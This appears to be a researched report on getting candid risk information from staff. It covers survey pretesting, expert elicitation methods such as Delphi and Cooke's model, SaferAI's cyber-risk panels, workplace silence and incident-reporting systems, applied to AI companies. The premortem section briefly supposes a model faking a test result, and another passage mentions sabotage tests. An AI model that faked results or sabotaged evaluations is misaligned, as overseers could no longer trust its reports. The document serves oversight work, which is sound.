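That interview depended entirely on her willingness to be candid. If she had been afraid of losing her job over the four seconds, she could have appeared to follow every instruction, described the grey box in detail and left out the fact that she wasn't reading. An interviewer can ask a witness to report everything but can't make her do it, and letting a reluctant witness lead the interview also lets her choose what to talk about. A long and vivid account may even make her seem more open than she is.

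With such a witness, the interviewer has to rely instead on specific questions and independent evidence. Asking for every detail may also make her more guarded, because a fuller account is easier to trace to her.

### Testing what a question means

In cognitive pretesting, a researcher interviews a few people like those who will answer a survey, before it goes out, to find out how they understand the questions. The standard handbook, *Cognitive Interviewing* (2005) by the American survey methodologist Gordon Willis, describes two main techniques.

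In a think-aloud interview, people say what they are thinking as they work out an answer. Most need practice, so Willis has them warm up by counting the windows in their home and describing what they picture as they count. Thinking aloud keeps the researcher's ideas from influencing the respondent, but some people find it unnatural and simply give the answer. In probing, the researcher asks follow-up questions, such as what a term means to the respondent, how they would put the question in their own words, or how they arrived at a number. Probes are easier for the respondent and can target a suspected weakness in the question. They can also create difficulties that wouldn't otherwise exist, since asking people to define an ordinary word can make almost anyone doubt its meaning. Most researchers combine the two methods.

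Pretesting mostly finds problems with how people understand the questions. It also finds questions that nobody could answer from memory and lists of answers that leave out the true one. These are failures at later steps in Tourangeau's four-step model.

Asking people whether they understood isn't enough. After the film experiment, Gabbert and colleagues interviewed everyone who had used the booklet, and all of them said that the information was clear and that they had followed the instructions. Yet their accounts were less accurate than those from the live interview, and the researchers concluded that the warning not to guess should have been plainer. In the forklift study, only 4 of the 46 people with the new form reported any confusing words, which included "substandard" and "safety culture". A probe such as "What does 'safety culture' mean to you?" would probably have shown that people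 who thought they understood the term disagreed about its meaning.

### "Drop-in replacement for a junior researcher"

AI companies want to know when their models can do the work of their own staff, and some ask the staff. They might ask, "Is the model a drop-in replacement for a junior researcher?" Some employees misread a similar threshold in Anthropic's survey, even though this kind of question sounds clear. The answers below are invented to show what a pretest might find.

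| Probe | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| "What is this question asking, in your own words?" | "Whether it's as clever as a new graduate." |
| "Who did you have in mind as a junior researcher?" | "My intern last summer." (Another person: "Someone with a doctorate and a year here.") |
| "How much would you have to check its work?" | "All of it. I took that for granted." |
| "What length of time were you thinking of?" | "An afternoon. Over a month it would lose the thread." |
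| "What would make you change your answer?" | "If you count the tools we're building for it, then yes." |

Two people could agree completely about what the model can do and still give opposite answers, one because the model outperforms an intern over an afternoon and the other because it can't run a project for a month. Counting their answers would measure how they interpreted the phrase.

A revised question might ask them to think of the last person who joined their team straight from a degree. It would then ask whether the model, with today's tools, could have done all of that person's work for the first three months with no more supervision than the person had. This version needs testing too, because some teams haven't hired anyone for two years, and "all" may be so strict that one trivial task decides the answer. If the original phrase comes from a company's safety policy, the pretest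 shows that the policy needs a definition, which someone with authority over the policy has to write.

### How many interviews, and does it work?

Researchers commonly interview around ten people, revise the questions and interview another ten. Whether that is enough depends on how common a problem is. If a share p of respondents would have the problem, and an interview with one of them reveals it with probability d, then n interviews will find it at least once with probability

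1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

If a fifth of the staff misread a question, and interviews reveal the misreading in half of those people, five interviews have a 41% chance of finding it, ten have 65% and thirty have 96%. Johnny Blair and Frederick Conrad (2011) used similar reasoning in *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, then checked it by drawing samples of different sizes from 90 real interviews. Small samples missed serious problems that larger ones consistently found. Ten interviews are still much better than none, as long as nobody treats the absence of problems as proof that the question is sound.

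There is less evidence that pretesting improves answers than its popularity suggests. The best studies find a problem with a question in the laboratory, then test the old and new wordings on a real survey sample. Willis and Susan Schechter did this in the 1990s, and the field results mostly matched their predictions. One question asked how much time people spent on strenuous activity on a typical day. In the pretest, inactive people seemed reluctant to answer "none". When the revised survey first asked whether people did any at all, many more said no. The original question presumed that everyone did some. Presumptive questions work well on people with something to hide, but this one had led some people to report exercise they hadn't done.

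Other results are less favorable to cognitive interviewing. Stanley Presser and Johnny Blair compared pretesting methods in 1994, and expert panels that only read the questionnaire found more problems than cognitive interviews did. Conrad and Blair later had several judges listen to the same interviews, and the judges often disagreed about whether a question had caused a problem. A longer list of problems may therefore contain more false alarms, and rewriting a question can introduce new faults. It seems best to have a few experts read the draft first, since that is quick, and then use the interviews to test the terms they disagree about.

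No AI company seems to have published a cognitive pretest of a staff survey or an incident form. One obstacle is the small number of respondents. If only 16 people are qualified to answer, ten pretest interviews would involve most of them, so the company would have to pretest the questions on people from neighbouring teams or recent leavers instead. It could also put the probes in the survey and ask all 16 what they took the phrase to mean and whom they had in mind when they answered. This would come too late to fix the question, but readers of the results could discard or reinterpret answers from people who had misunderstood it.

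## Structured elicitation: obtaining risk estimates that people would not volunteer

In 1986 the physicist Richard Feynman joined the presidential commission investigating the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. A rubber seal in a booster rocket had failed. Senior managers at NASA said they hadn't known about the trouble with the seals, although engineers had been writing alarmed letters about it. Feynman wondered whether managers and engineers had a similar gap in knowledge about other parts of the shuttle, so he asked to meet some of the engineers who worked on its main engines.

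Feynman (1987) described the meeting in a lecture. He had asked to see the engineers without their managers, but a manager came too, and the group had prepared a 123-page presentation. After two hours they had covered 20 pages, and Feynman gave each person a piece of paper and asked for the probability that a flight would fail because of its engines. All three engineers wrote about 1 in 200. The manager wrote "Cannot quantify" and described the studies and checks behind the engines' reliability. When Feynman pressed him for a number, he put the chance of success at 100%, then added "minus epsilon", and finally said that epsilon was 1 in 100,000.

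The figure of 1 in 100 that retellings often attribute to the engineers came from Louis Ullian, NASA's range safety officer. He had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosives so that ground control could destroy it if it was falling on a city. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman's appendix to the commission's report, explains that Ullian had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Ullian thought great care in choosing and inspecting parts might bring the failure rate slightly below 1 in 100. NASA's senior managers told him the figure was 1 in 100,000.

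The engineers also disagreed with one another. In the appendix, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put the engine risk at 1 in 300, engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100. The usual lesson that engineers tell the truth and managers don't is too simple, because the Rocketdyne engineers' estimate was closer to that of NASA's management than to that of the Marshall engineers.

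Over its lifetime the shuttle lost 2 of its 135 flights, so Ullian was much closer to the truth than the managers. Neither loss was due to the main engines, but this doesn't vindicate the manager at the meeting, because even an engine risk of 1 in 200 per flight would have left an even chance of 135 flights without an engine disaster.

Feynman's method worked partly because everyone wrote an answer before hearing anyone else's, so the manager's figure couldn't influence the engineers. It also helped that everyone answered the same question, and because it asked for a number, the manager's first reply was obviously not an answer. But the answers weren't private, since the manager was in the room and Feynman showed him the other slips straight away. The engineers may have been candid because a shuttle had already exploded, or because there were three of them, and an evaluator who doubts a model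 that is about to be released has neither advantage.

### Four ways to run a panel

Structured elicitation uses a fixed procedure to obtain probabilities or quantities from several people and combine them. The best-known procedures all start, as Feynman did, by asking each person separately for a number. They differ mainly in whether people then talk to each other and in how they combine the answers into one estimate.

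In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War, panel members never need to meet. A facilitator sends everyone the same question, and they reply separately with an estimate and their reasons. The facilitator circulates a summary without names, people revise their estimates, and the process repeats for another round or two. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the core principles as repeated rounds, anonymised feedback and controlled interaction. The anonymity lets a junior evaluator contradict the head of research without either of them knowing it. The facilitator still knows who said what, so an AI company would do well to choose one from outside. The method's main weakness is that people may move towards the group's view because they are outnumbered rather than persuaded.

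The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) allows discussion but doesn't seek agreement. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) classes it as a hybrid of group discussion and mathematical averaging. An assessor using the protocol might ask a panel for the probability that, within six months of a model's release, someone uses it to carry out a cyberattack causing over $10 million in damage that they couldn't have carried out without the model.

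1. Each person looks into the question alone and gives four numbers, for example a lowest plausible value of 1%, a highest of 15%, a best guess of 4%, and 70% confidence that the truth lies between the first two.
2. The panel members see one another's numbers and discuss them with a facilitator. The aim is to share evidence and find out whether everyone has understood the question in the same way.
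3. Each person privately gives a second set of four numbers.
4. The facilitator combines the second set, usually by averaging.

Letting people state their own confidence is supposed to make them less overconfident than asking everyone for, say, a 90% range.

In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, panel members first write down their own judgements, and the facilitator plots them as curves for everyone to see and discuss. The group then agrees on the curve that a rational, impartial observer would draw after hearing the whole discussion. Nobody has to give up a personal opinion, which makes agreement easier. But the group reaches that agreement in open discussion, where a senior person can dominate. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, warn that methods based on group interaction can fail to overcome such dynamics.

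*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) compares SHELF with its main rival, the classical model of the mathematician Roger Cooke. In Cooke's model, the experts don't have to agree or even meet. They answer target questions, which nobody can answer for certain, and calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. How well each expert does on the calibration questions determines how much weight their answers to the target questions get.

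### Scoring an expert against known answers

An expert in Cooke's model usually answers each question with three numbers. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 95% chance that it is below the third. An AI evaluator might say 8, 15 and 25 when asked how many of 40 security tasks a certain model solved. The three numbers create four bands, and if she is well calibrated, the true values will fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

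Suppose she answers 20 calibration questions with these results:

| Where the true value fell | Expected | Observed | Observed × ln(observed / expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below her lowest number | 1 | 4 | 5.55 |
| Between her lowest and middle numbers | 9 | 6 | −2.43 |
| Between her middle and highest numbers | 9 | 6 | −2.43 |
| Above her highest number | 1 | 4 | 5.55 |

Eight answers fell outside her ranges, when there should have been two. The test statistic is twice the sum of the last column, or about 12.4. Statisticians compare it with a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (three rather than four because the counts must add up to 20). The resulting p-value, which is her calibration score in Cooke's model, is about 0.006. A perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly by chance about six times in a thousand.

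A colleague whose true values fell 1, 8, 10 and 1 would score 0.97. Someone who gave such wide ranges that all 20 values fell inside them, ten on each side of the middle number, would score 0.24. To discourage such caution, the model also gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and multiplies it by the calibration score to get her weight. Information scores usually differ by a factor of about three within a panel, according to Colson and Cooke, while calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands, so nobody can make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges. Even if the first evaluator's information score were twice her colleague's, she would get only about 1% of the weight in a panel of two. She might well get none, because the model also drops everyone below a cut-off, which the analyst sets at whatever level gives the combined estimate its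 best score on the calibration questions.

Most experts do badly on this test. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reanalysed 45 published studies and found that 75% of the 453 experts scored below 0.05. The model usually relies on the best one or two people in a panel. In a study of political violence, all 15 experts who answered every question scored below 0.001, and one of them received 98% of the weight.

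The test doesn't measure whether an expert is being honest. A release manager could do his best on 20 questions about past benchmarks, earn a high weight, and then understate the risk from his own product. Colson and Cooke accept that an answer can be checked against the facts but not against what the expert really believes. Cooke's model assumes that experts are sincere, whereas the Bayesian truth serum is designed to reward sincerity when nobody knows the answer.

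### Does weighting help?

The best evidence for weighting comes from *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), which analysed 49 studies with 530 experts. It calculated weights from 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested the result on the rest. The weighted combination scored higher than an equal-weight one in 42 of the 49 studies. Nearly all the benefit came from narrower ranges. Calibration was slightly worse, with an average score of 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfect assessor would average 0.5.

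Cooke's critics object that this kind of contest uses his own scoring formula. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises this objection to an earlier comparison, in which performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. That comparison also used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them. The newer study uses different questions for each step but still uses Cooke's formula.

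Cooke and colleagues also report how far each method's central estimate was from the truth, a measure that doesn't depend on the formula. The usual practice of averaging everyone's best guess did worst. Averaging the experts' whole probability distributions and taking the middle of the result reduced the typical error by about 32%, and adding performance weights brought the reduction to about 39%. (The paper gives 46% and 65%, but those figures are how much larger the error was under the usual practice.) Most of the improvement therefore came from asking people for ranges and combining them properly, which requires no calibration questions.

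In one example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200, but their middle estimates averaged 533 because a few were very high. Both ways of combining the experts' full distributions came close to 200. Averaging the ends of people's ranges is also a mistake. If one expert says 0 to 1 and another says 10 to 11, the average is 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts think is wrong. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, adds that a few experts' errors are so large that averages of single-number forecasts may never stabilize, however many people take part.

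Another dispute is whether the scores measure skill or luck. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe questioned the case for weighting in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), and Williams and colleagues cite their point that the weights are themselves uncertain. Half of the studies that Calleo reanalysed had ten calibration questions or fewer. To answer such doubts, Cooke and colleagues shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel. If the differences between experts were luck, the shuffled panels should have looked like the real ones, and they clearly didn't. Some people are better at this than others, but that doesn't show that ten questions can reliably identify them. The benefit of weighting also depends on having somebody good on the panel, and it was much smaller in studies where even the best expert was poorly calibrated.

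Calleo identifies a further problem, which could easily arise with AI. The test treats the calibration questions as independent, but they often share a cause. If all 20 were about one family of models, a single surprising release could put most of the true values above everyone's ranges, and good experts would fail the test together. In three studies that asked about the same quantities in different regions and years, 18 to 21 questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Calleo's simulations also suggest that the cut-off reduces accuracy. On new questions, weighting without it produced errors 13% to 19% smaller than equal weighting did, while weighting with it gained little or nothing.

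For a company with eight evaluators and a week to spare, equal weights are probably good enough, provided that everyone gives a range. Hanea and Nane, who are sympathetic to Cooke's method, call it fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. A few calibration questions would still help show whether the panel as a whole is overconfident. Letting people weight their own estimates is worse than either method, since confidence is a poor guide to knowledge. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* cites research in which women rated their own expertise lower than men rated theirs.

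### The premortem

All these methods put numbers on risks that somebody has already thought to ask about, whereas a premortem gets people to name the risks. Gary Klein, who also developed the critical decision method, popularised premortems in the 2007 Harvard Business Review article *Performing a Project Premortem*. Before a project starts, its leader asks the team to imagine that the project has failed disastrously. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason each until they have a full list, which the leader uses to improve the plan.

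It works much like a presumptive question. Someone who says in a planning meeting that the project might fail can sound disloyal, but once the leader has announced the failure, the person with the best explanation looks clever.

The evidence for the premortem is weaker than its popularity suggests. Guides often repeat Klein's claim that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to identify the correct reasons for future outcomes by 30%. Klein credited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, but that study examined how many reasons people gave and of what kind, not whether the reasons were correct. People in the study explained an event more fully when they took it as certain, whether it lay in the past or the future, which suggests that certainty matters more than looking back from the future.

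Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem itself in 2010 by having 178 people review a plan for a swine flu epidemic. The premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than other exercises, such as listing its pros and cons. Lower confidence is useful if a team is overconfident, as most are, but the experiment couldn't show whether people had found the plan's real weaknesses.

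Before releasing a model, a team could imagine that the company had to withdraw it three months later, and each member could list possible reasons. Two changes would probably make this exercise more useful to an assessor, although nobody seems to have tested them. The facilitator could collect the lists and read them out, so that nobody has to raise an unwelcome concern in front of the boss. The facilitator could also ask whether anyone has already seen signs of each problem. Otherwise, an engineer who has watched the model fake a test result could present it as a hypothetical.

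### From benchmark scores to estimates of harm

AI companies measure what their models can do far more often than they estimate how much harm might follow. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has tried to use expert panels to turn those measurements into risk estimates. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online pilot that used the IDEA protocol. The researchers told the experts that a criminal group trying to build malware for an attack on a large company would succeed 25% of the time without AI. They then showed the experts five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The fastest human team had needed seven minutes for the easiest task and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that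 task were the hardest the group's AI model could solve.

Of the 20 experts invited to join the panel, 11 accepted, 9 came and 7 stayed to the end. The researchers excluded two who had misread the question, which left five estimates for the hardest task. The experts had worked in two separate groups. The final estimates for that task were 70%, 70% and 75% in one group, and 38% and 38% in the other. The average is 58%, about 12 percentage points from the closest individual estimate.

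Each group had settled on its own argument. The first group argued that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. The second argued that real malware development is much messier than a contest puzzle. One member of the second group wrote that the discussion had convinced them to think less about how hard the task was and more about whether it resembled a real network. This is a good reason to change an estimate, but it also means that the five estimates aren't really independent. With so few people, nobody can tell whether the discussions caused the split or the two groups happened to start with different views.

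The discussions helped to expose ambiguity. Participants asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. Cognitive pretesting would have caught some of this before the workshop. The experts also had only seven and a half minutes to study each task before giving a first estimate.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. The chance of success depends on a series of steps, such as getting into a network and then moving around inside it. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*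 (2025), explains that SaferAI would prefer to calculate the risk directly from what models can do, but uses experts because nobody yet knows how to do that.

Only one of the nine models, on ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized companies, used a human panel. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They asked each expert to estimate up to 50 values, with ranges and reasons, in two rounds with a workshop in between. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more about quantities as the imagined AI became more capable. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

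An expert whose view is far from everyone else's should normally be less certain and give a wider range. For each expert, Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between distance from the others' views and width of range, which would be 1 for someone who always followed this pattern. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts took little account of how unusual their views were.

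For the other eight models, the researchers asked a language model to play five cybersecurity experts. On the one model where they could compare, the simulated experts' probabilities were close to the human ones, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human panel's estimate of how much AI increased the total risk was higher, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Nobody knows the true figure, so we can't yet tell which panel was more accurate. Simulated experts are cheap and may turn out to be good forecasters, but they can't replace a panel of staff, because they can't reveal something an engineer saw and kept quiet about.

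Murray and colleagues acknowledge that attackers don't publish their failures, that the models include little about how defenders will adapt, and that the ranges probably understate rare catastrophes. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

### Experts with no track record

One objection to these methods is that nobody has a track record of predicting harms that have never happened. Weather forecasters learn every day whether they were right, but someone who puts the chance of losing control of an AI system at 2%, and anyone who relies on that estimate, may never find out.

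Cooke's answer is to score people on related questions. AI evaluators could predict how a new model will do on tests nobody has run yet, how many security incidents a company will log next quarter, or how much AI will speed up one of their own tasks. But people who score well on such questions may not be good at estimating the risk of a catastrophe. The cross-validation by Cooke and colleagues shows only that people who do well on some of a study's calibration questions tend to do well on the rest.

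The skill probably carries over better to harms that resemble things experts can measure. Colson and Cooke give the toxicity of a new substance in humans as an ideal subject for expert judgement, because scientists could measure it in principle and may already have results from animals. They put the behaviour of a god at the other extreme. AI-assisted ransomware is fairly close to the ideal, since there are records of past attacks and tests of current models. Loss of control over a system much more capable than any that exists is further from it. Colson and Cooke also cite a warning that nobody may have the expertise to predict outcomes that depend heavily on behaviour, as both of these harms do.

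A second reply is to divide an unprecedented harm into steps, some of which have happened before, as SaferAI did. This lets experts say which step they disagree about, but small errors multiply. If a panel overestimates each of six steps by 50%, its final estimate will be more than 11 times too high. The list of steps may also leave out the way the harm comes about.

Defenders of elicitation also point out that a company can't release a model without judging that the risk is acceptable, and that a published number gives outsiders a specific claim to dispute. This is a good reason to publish the number, but it doesn't show that the number is accurate. Although it looks more solid, an estimate of 3.7% from nine people is often no more reliable than "we think this is unlikely".

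The missing track record matters much less to an assessor who mainly wants to know what staff are keeping to themselves. Feynman learned that the engineers and their manager had very different beliefs about the engines' failure rate without knowing the true rate. If an AI company's evaluators put the chance of a serious incident at 1 in 20 and the people who approve releases put it at 1 in 2,000, the assessor should find out why, whichever group is right. It would be safest for someone outside the company to collect the estimates and report only each group's median, and only for groups large enough that nobody can work out who said what. The assessor can then ask each group what it has seen that the other hasn't.

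## Silence, bad news and reporting systems at work

Interviews, surveys and expert panels depend on somebody asking, but many problems at work become known only if an employee raises them unprompted, usually with someone who can affect her career. Field studies of offices, hospitals and software projects suggest that people often keep quiet.

### What employees keep from their bosses

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 part-time business students who worked full-time in fields such as finance, consulting and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four remembered at least one important concern they had felt unable to raise with a superior. Only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up at work.

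They most often avoided talking about the competence of a colleague or boss (37.5%), followed by problems with how the organisation worked (35%) and pay (27.5%). A fifth mentioned ethics or fairness. An AI assessor most needs to hear about the first two subjects, which can be hard to separate because an evaluator who thinks a safety test is badly designed usually knows who designed it.

Most people gave several reasons for their silence. These were the consequences they expected if they spoke:

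| Expected consequence | Interviewees who mentioned it (of 40) |
|---|---|
| Others would label them a troublemaker or complainer | 12 |
| They would damage a relationship they relied on | 11 |
| Nothing would change | 10 |
| They would lose their job, a promotion or good assignments | 9 |
| They would embarrass or harm someone else | 8 |

Milliken and colleagues stress that fear of a bad label was the most common reason for staying silent, but each reason was given by only one more person than the next, so the order means little. It matters more that only 9 of the 40 people mentioned punishment. A rule against sacking people who raise concerns doesn't address most of the other reasons. One woman at a financial firm said that people who get a reputation for being difficult find it very hard to get any work done and that many leave, which could happen without her employer breaking any law.

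Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 thought their colleagues knew about the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Some had learnt to keep quiet by watching what happened to others, as staff at OpenAI may have done after the dismissals in 2026. Shared silence can help an assessor, because if one engineer admits to a concern she has never raised, several of her colleagues can probably confirm it.

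The 85% figure can't be generalized to all employees. The volunteers knew that the interviews were about speaking up at work, so people with a story to tell may have been more likely to come forward. Interviewees also counted as silent if they had kept quiet even once, and they had been in their jobs for four years on average.

Morrison's later work puts more weight on futility. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three studies by Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan: a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. They found that feeling powerless was one of the root causes of silence. If so, a company may hear more from its staff by visibly acting on a few concerns than by promising again that nobody will suffer for raising them.

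### When more reported errors are a good sign

Hospital units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have more drug errors and near misses, according to *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Psych Safety's summary of a 1996 paper by Amy Edmondson. She had expected units with better leaders to make fewer errors. Medical investigators studied eight units at two teaching hospitals for six months, reading charts, visiting daily and collecting confidential reports from staff. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors or near misses per thousand patient days. The correlation between the units' rankings on coaching and on errors was 0.74.

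Edmondson's explanation is that staff in well-led units were more willing to talk about their mistakes. The number of errors that anyone detects depends on how many happen and on how many people disclose:

detected errors = actual errors × share that come to light

Suppose one unit makes 10 errors per thousand patient days and records 80% of them, while another makes 20 and records only 20%. The records will show 8 errors for the first unit and 4 for the second, so the more dangerous unit will look twice as safe.

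Several details of the study fit this explanation. The correlation between coaching and error rates was 0.79 for errors that investigators knew about only because someone had volunteered them, but 0.31 for errors that also appeared in the charts. Harm that didn't involve human error was unrelated to leadership, which makes it less likely that the well-led units had sicker patients. A second researcher, who didn't know the error rates, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. In the least open unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

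With only eight units, though, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be chance. A direct measure of staff's willingness to report errors correlated less strongly with the error rate (0.55), and that correlation was not statistically significant. Edmondson acknowledges that her data can't separate actual errors from detected ones, so the well-led units may or may not have been safer. The study does establish that a low error count could mean either that few errors happened or that few were detected.

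If one team at an AI company files twenty reports of strange model behaviour in a quarter and another files none, the second team may have a better model or may just be reporting less. Someone from neither team could check by reading a random sample of transcripts from both. A manager who instead sets a target of fewer reports will probably meet it without learning anything about the models.

### Reports that look better than the project

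A manager who has to file a monthly report can't stay silent, but she can still withhold bad news by slanting the report. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) cites an estimate from *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007) that 60% of status reports on high-risk software projects are biased, and that the bias is twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. Out of 100 reports, about 40 would make the project look better than the manager believes it is, and 20 would make it look worse.

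These figures come from a simulation based on the opinions of a few risk experts and 56 project managers. Nobody compared reports with the true state of real projects, so the 60% is closer to an informed guess than to a measurement. The direction is plausible, and the pessimistic fifth is a good reason not to assume that all shading hides bad news. A manager might exaggerate a delay to get more staff, or so that she can later deliver early.

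A project manager may honestly misjudge how much work remains and also shade her report. Each layer of management may then misjudge and soften the report it receives. Even if no one lies, "some evaluators have doubts about the sabotage tests" may have become "testing is nearly complete" by the time a release decision reaches the top of an AI company.

Keil and colleagues found that sending in auditors can make project teams report less openly. They conducted 118 interviews with 95 people about nine computing projects in the agencies of a US state, all subject to the state's oversight board. On some projects, the team thought the auditors' scrutiny was unfair and added nothing, so it began to report defensively. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and demanded more, which made the team even more guarded. Keil and colleagues call this a self-reinforcing cycle of distrust.

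Nine projects can't show how common the cycle is or whether their reports would have been more honest without auditors. The oversight board also sponsored the research, which may have affected what people said about the board. But the cycle could easily arise between an AI company and an external assessor. If an assessor responds to every vague answer with fifty more questions, staff may learn to give answers that prompt none. It would probably help if the assessor said at the start which findings would change their conclusions and which would not, so that an engineer could mention a minor fault without expecting to spend a week on it.

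### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their airline, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were unlikely to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so the next year the FAA handed the scheme to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

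Under the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot who has, for example, flown at the wrong altitude sends NASA an account of what happened, with her name and telephone number on a separate strip of the form. Analysts read the account and may ring her with questions. NASA then returns the strip to her with a date stamp and keeps no record of who she is, so her report is confidential at first and anonymous afterwards. Analysts also remove identifying details from her account before it goes into the public database, as NASA ASRS's *ASRS Database Online* explains.

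NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the rules that give her two kinds of legal protection. A federal regulation stops the FAA from using the report itself to take action against her, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns from another source that she broke a rule, it will normally waive the penalty once she produces the stamped strip, though the finding that she broke the rule still stands. She qualifies for the waiver only if the violation was not deliberate, the FAA had not found her in violation in the previous five years, and she filed within 10 days of the incident. CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* says the authorities can extend that deadline for good cause.

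NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to its newsletter, *CALLBACK*. Nobody knows how many incidents go unreported, so the reporting rate is unknown. The waiver probably skews which incidents get reported, since a pilot has more reason to file when a controller noticed her mistake than when nobody did. NASA doesn't verify the reports. They are useful for discovering that a kind of error exists, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it happens.

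Removing names would protect people less in an AI version of aviation's reporting system, because thousands of pilots fly the same routes, while only a handful of engineers may have worked on a particular training run. A third party could reduce this risk by publishing only patterns that appear at several companies.

The other difficulty is that an outside body can waive only the penalties it imposes itself. The FAA could offer pilots a waiver because they feared a penalty from the FAA. An AI engineer is more likely to fear her employer, and no outside body can promise that her employer will keep giving her interesting work.

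### Why hospitals miss most harm

Hospitals also have reporting systems, but these have been much less successful. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) took cases of harm it had already identified among older and disabled patients discharged in October 2008 and asked the hospitals whether their own systems contained them. All 189 hospitals had a reporting system, but staff had reported only an estimated 14% of the harm.

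Staff were no better at reporting serious cases. HHS OIG found that they had reported two of the 18 that ended in death or permanent disability. Four of the patients in the unreported cases bled to death after receiving blood-thinning drugs.

The inspector general's office asked hospital administrators why so much harm had gone unreported. They thought that in most cases, 62% of all the harm, staff hadn't realised there was anything to report, because nobody had made an obvious mistake or the harm was a known side effect, minor or common. The other unreported cases, 25% of the total, were of kinds that staff usually do report, and the administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would do it. Staff had reported every fall in the sample, since hospitals train them to report falls, but only 1 of 17 cases of harm from catheters.

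Fear hardly appears in this explanation, perhaps because it came from administrators, whom a frightened nurse would be least likely to tell. In *Medical errors*, a survey of staff at a hospital in Kuwait, 56.5% named the organisation's culture as an obstacle to reporting, 47.6% a lack of knowledge and 38.1% complicated forms. Some also mentioned fear of prosecution or said they never saw any result. A survey of one hospital in another country can't establish why American nurses didn't report, but it suggests the administrators' list was incomplete.

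Problems also go unreported for a more ordinary reason, which is that competent people fix them and move on. Observers who followed 26 nurses in nine American hospitals saw them run into obstacles such as missing supplies almost once an hour. In 93% of cases, the nurse worked around the obstacle and told nobody who could have prevented it from happening again. On-call engineers who restart a stuck AI agent several times a night are likely to do the same.

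Reporting also accomplished little. The hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 cases staff had reported, and changed a policy or practice because of five. The administrators said that most of the others didn't point to a wider fault. That may well be true, but a nurse who has filled in several forms and seen nothing change could reasonably stop reporting.

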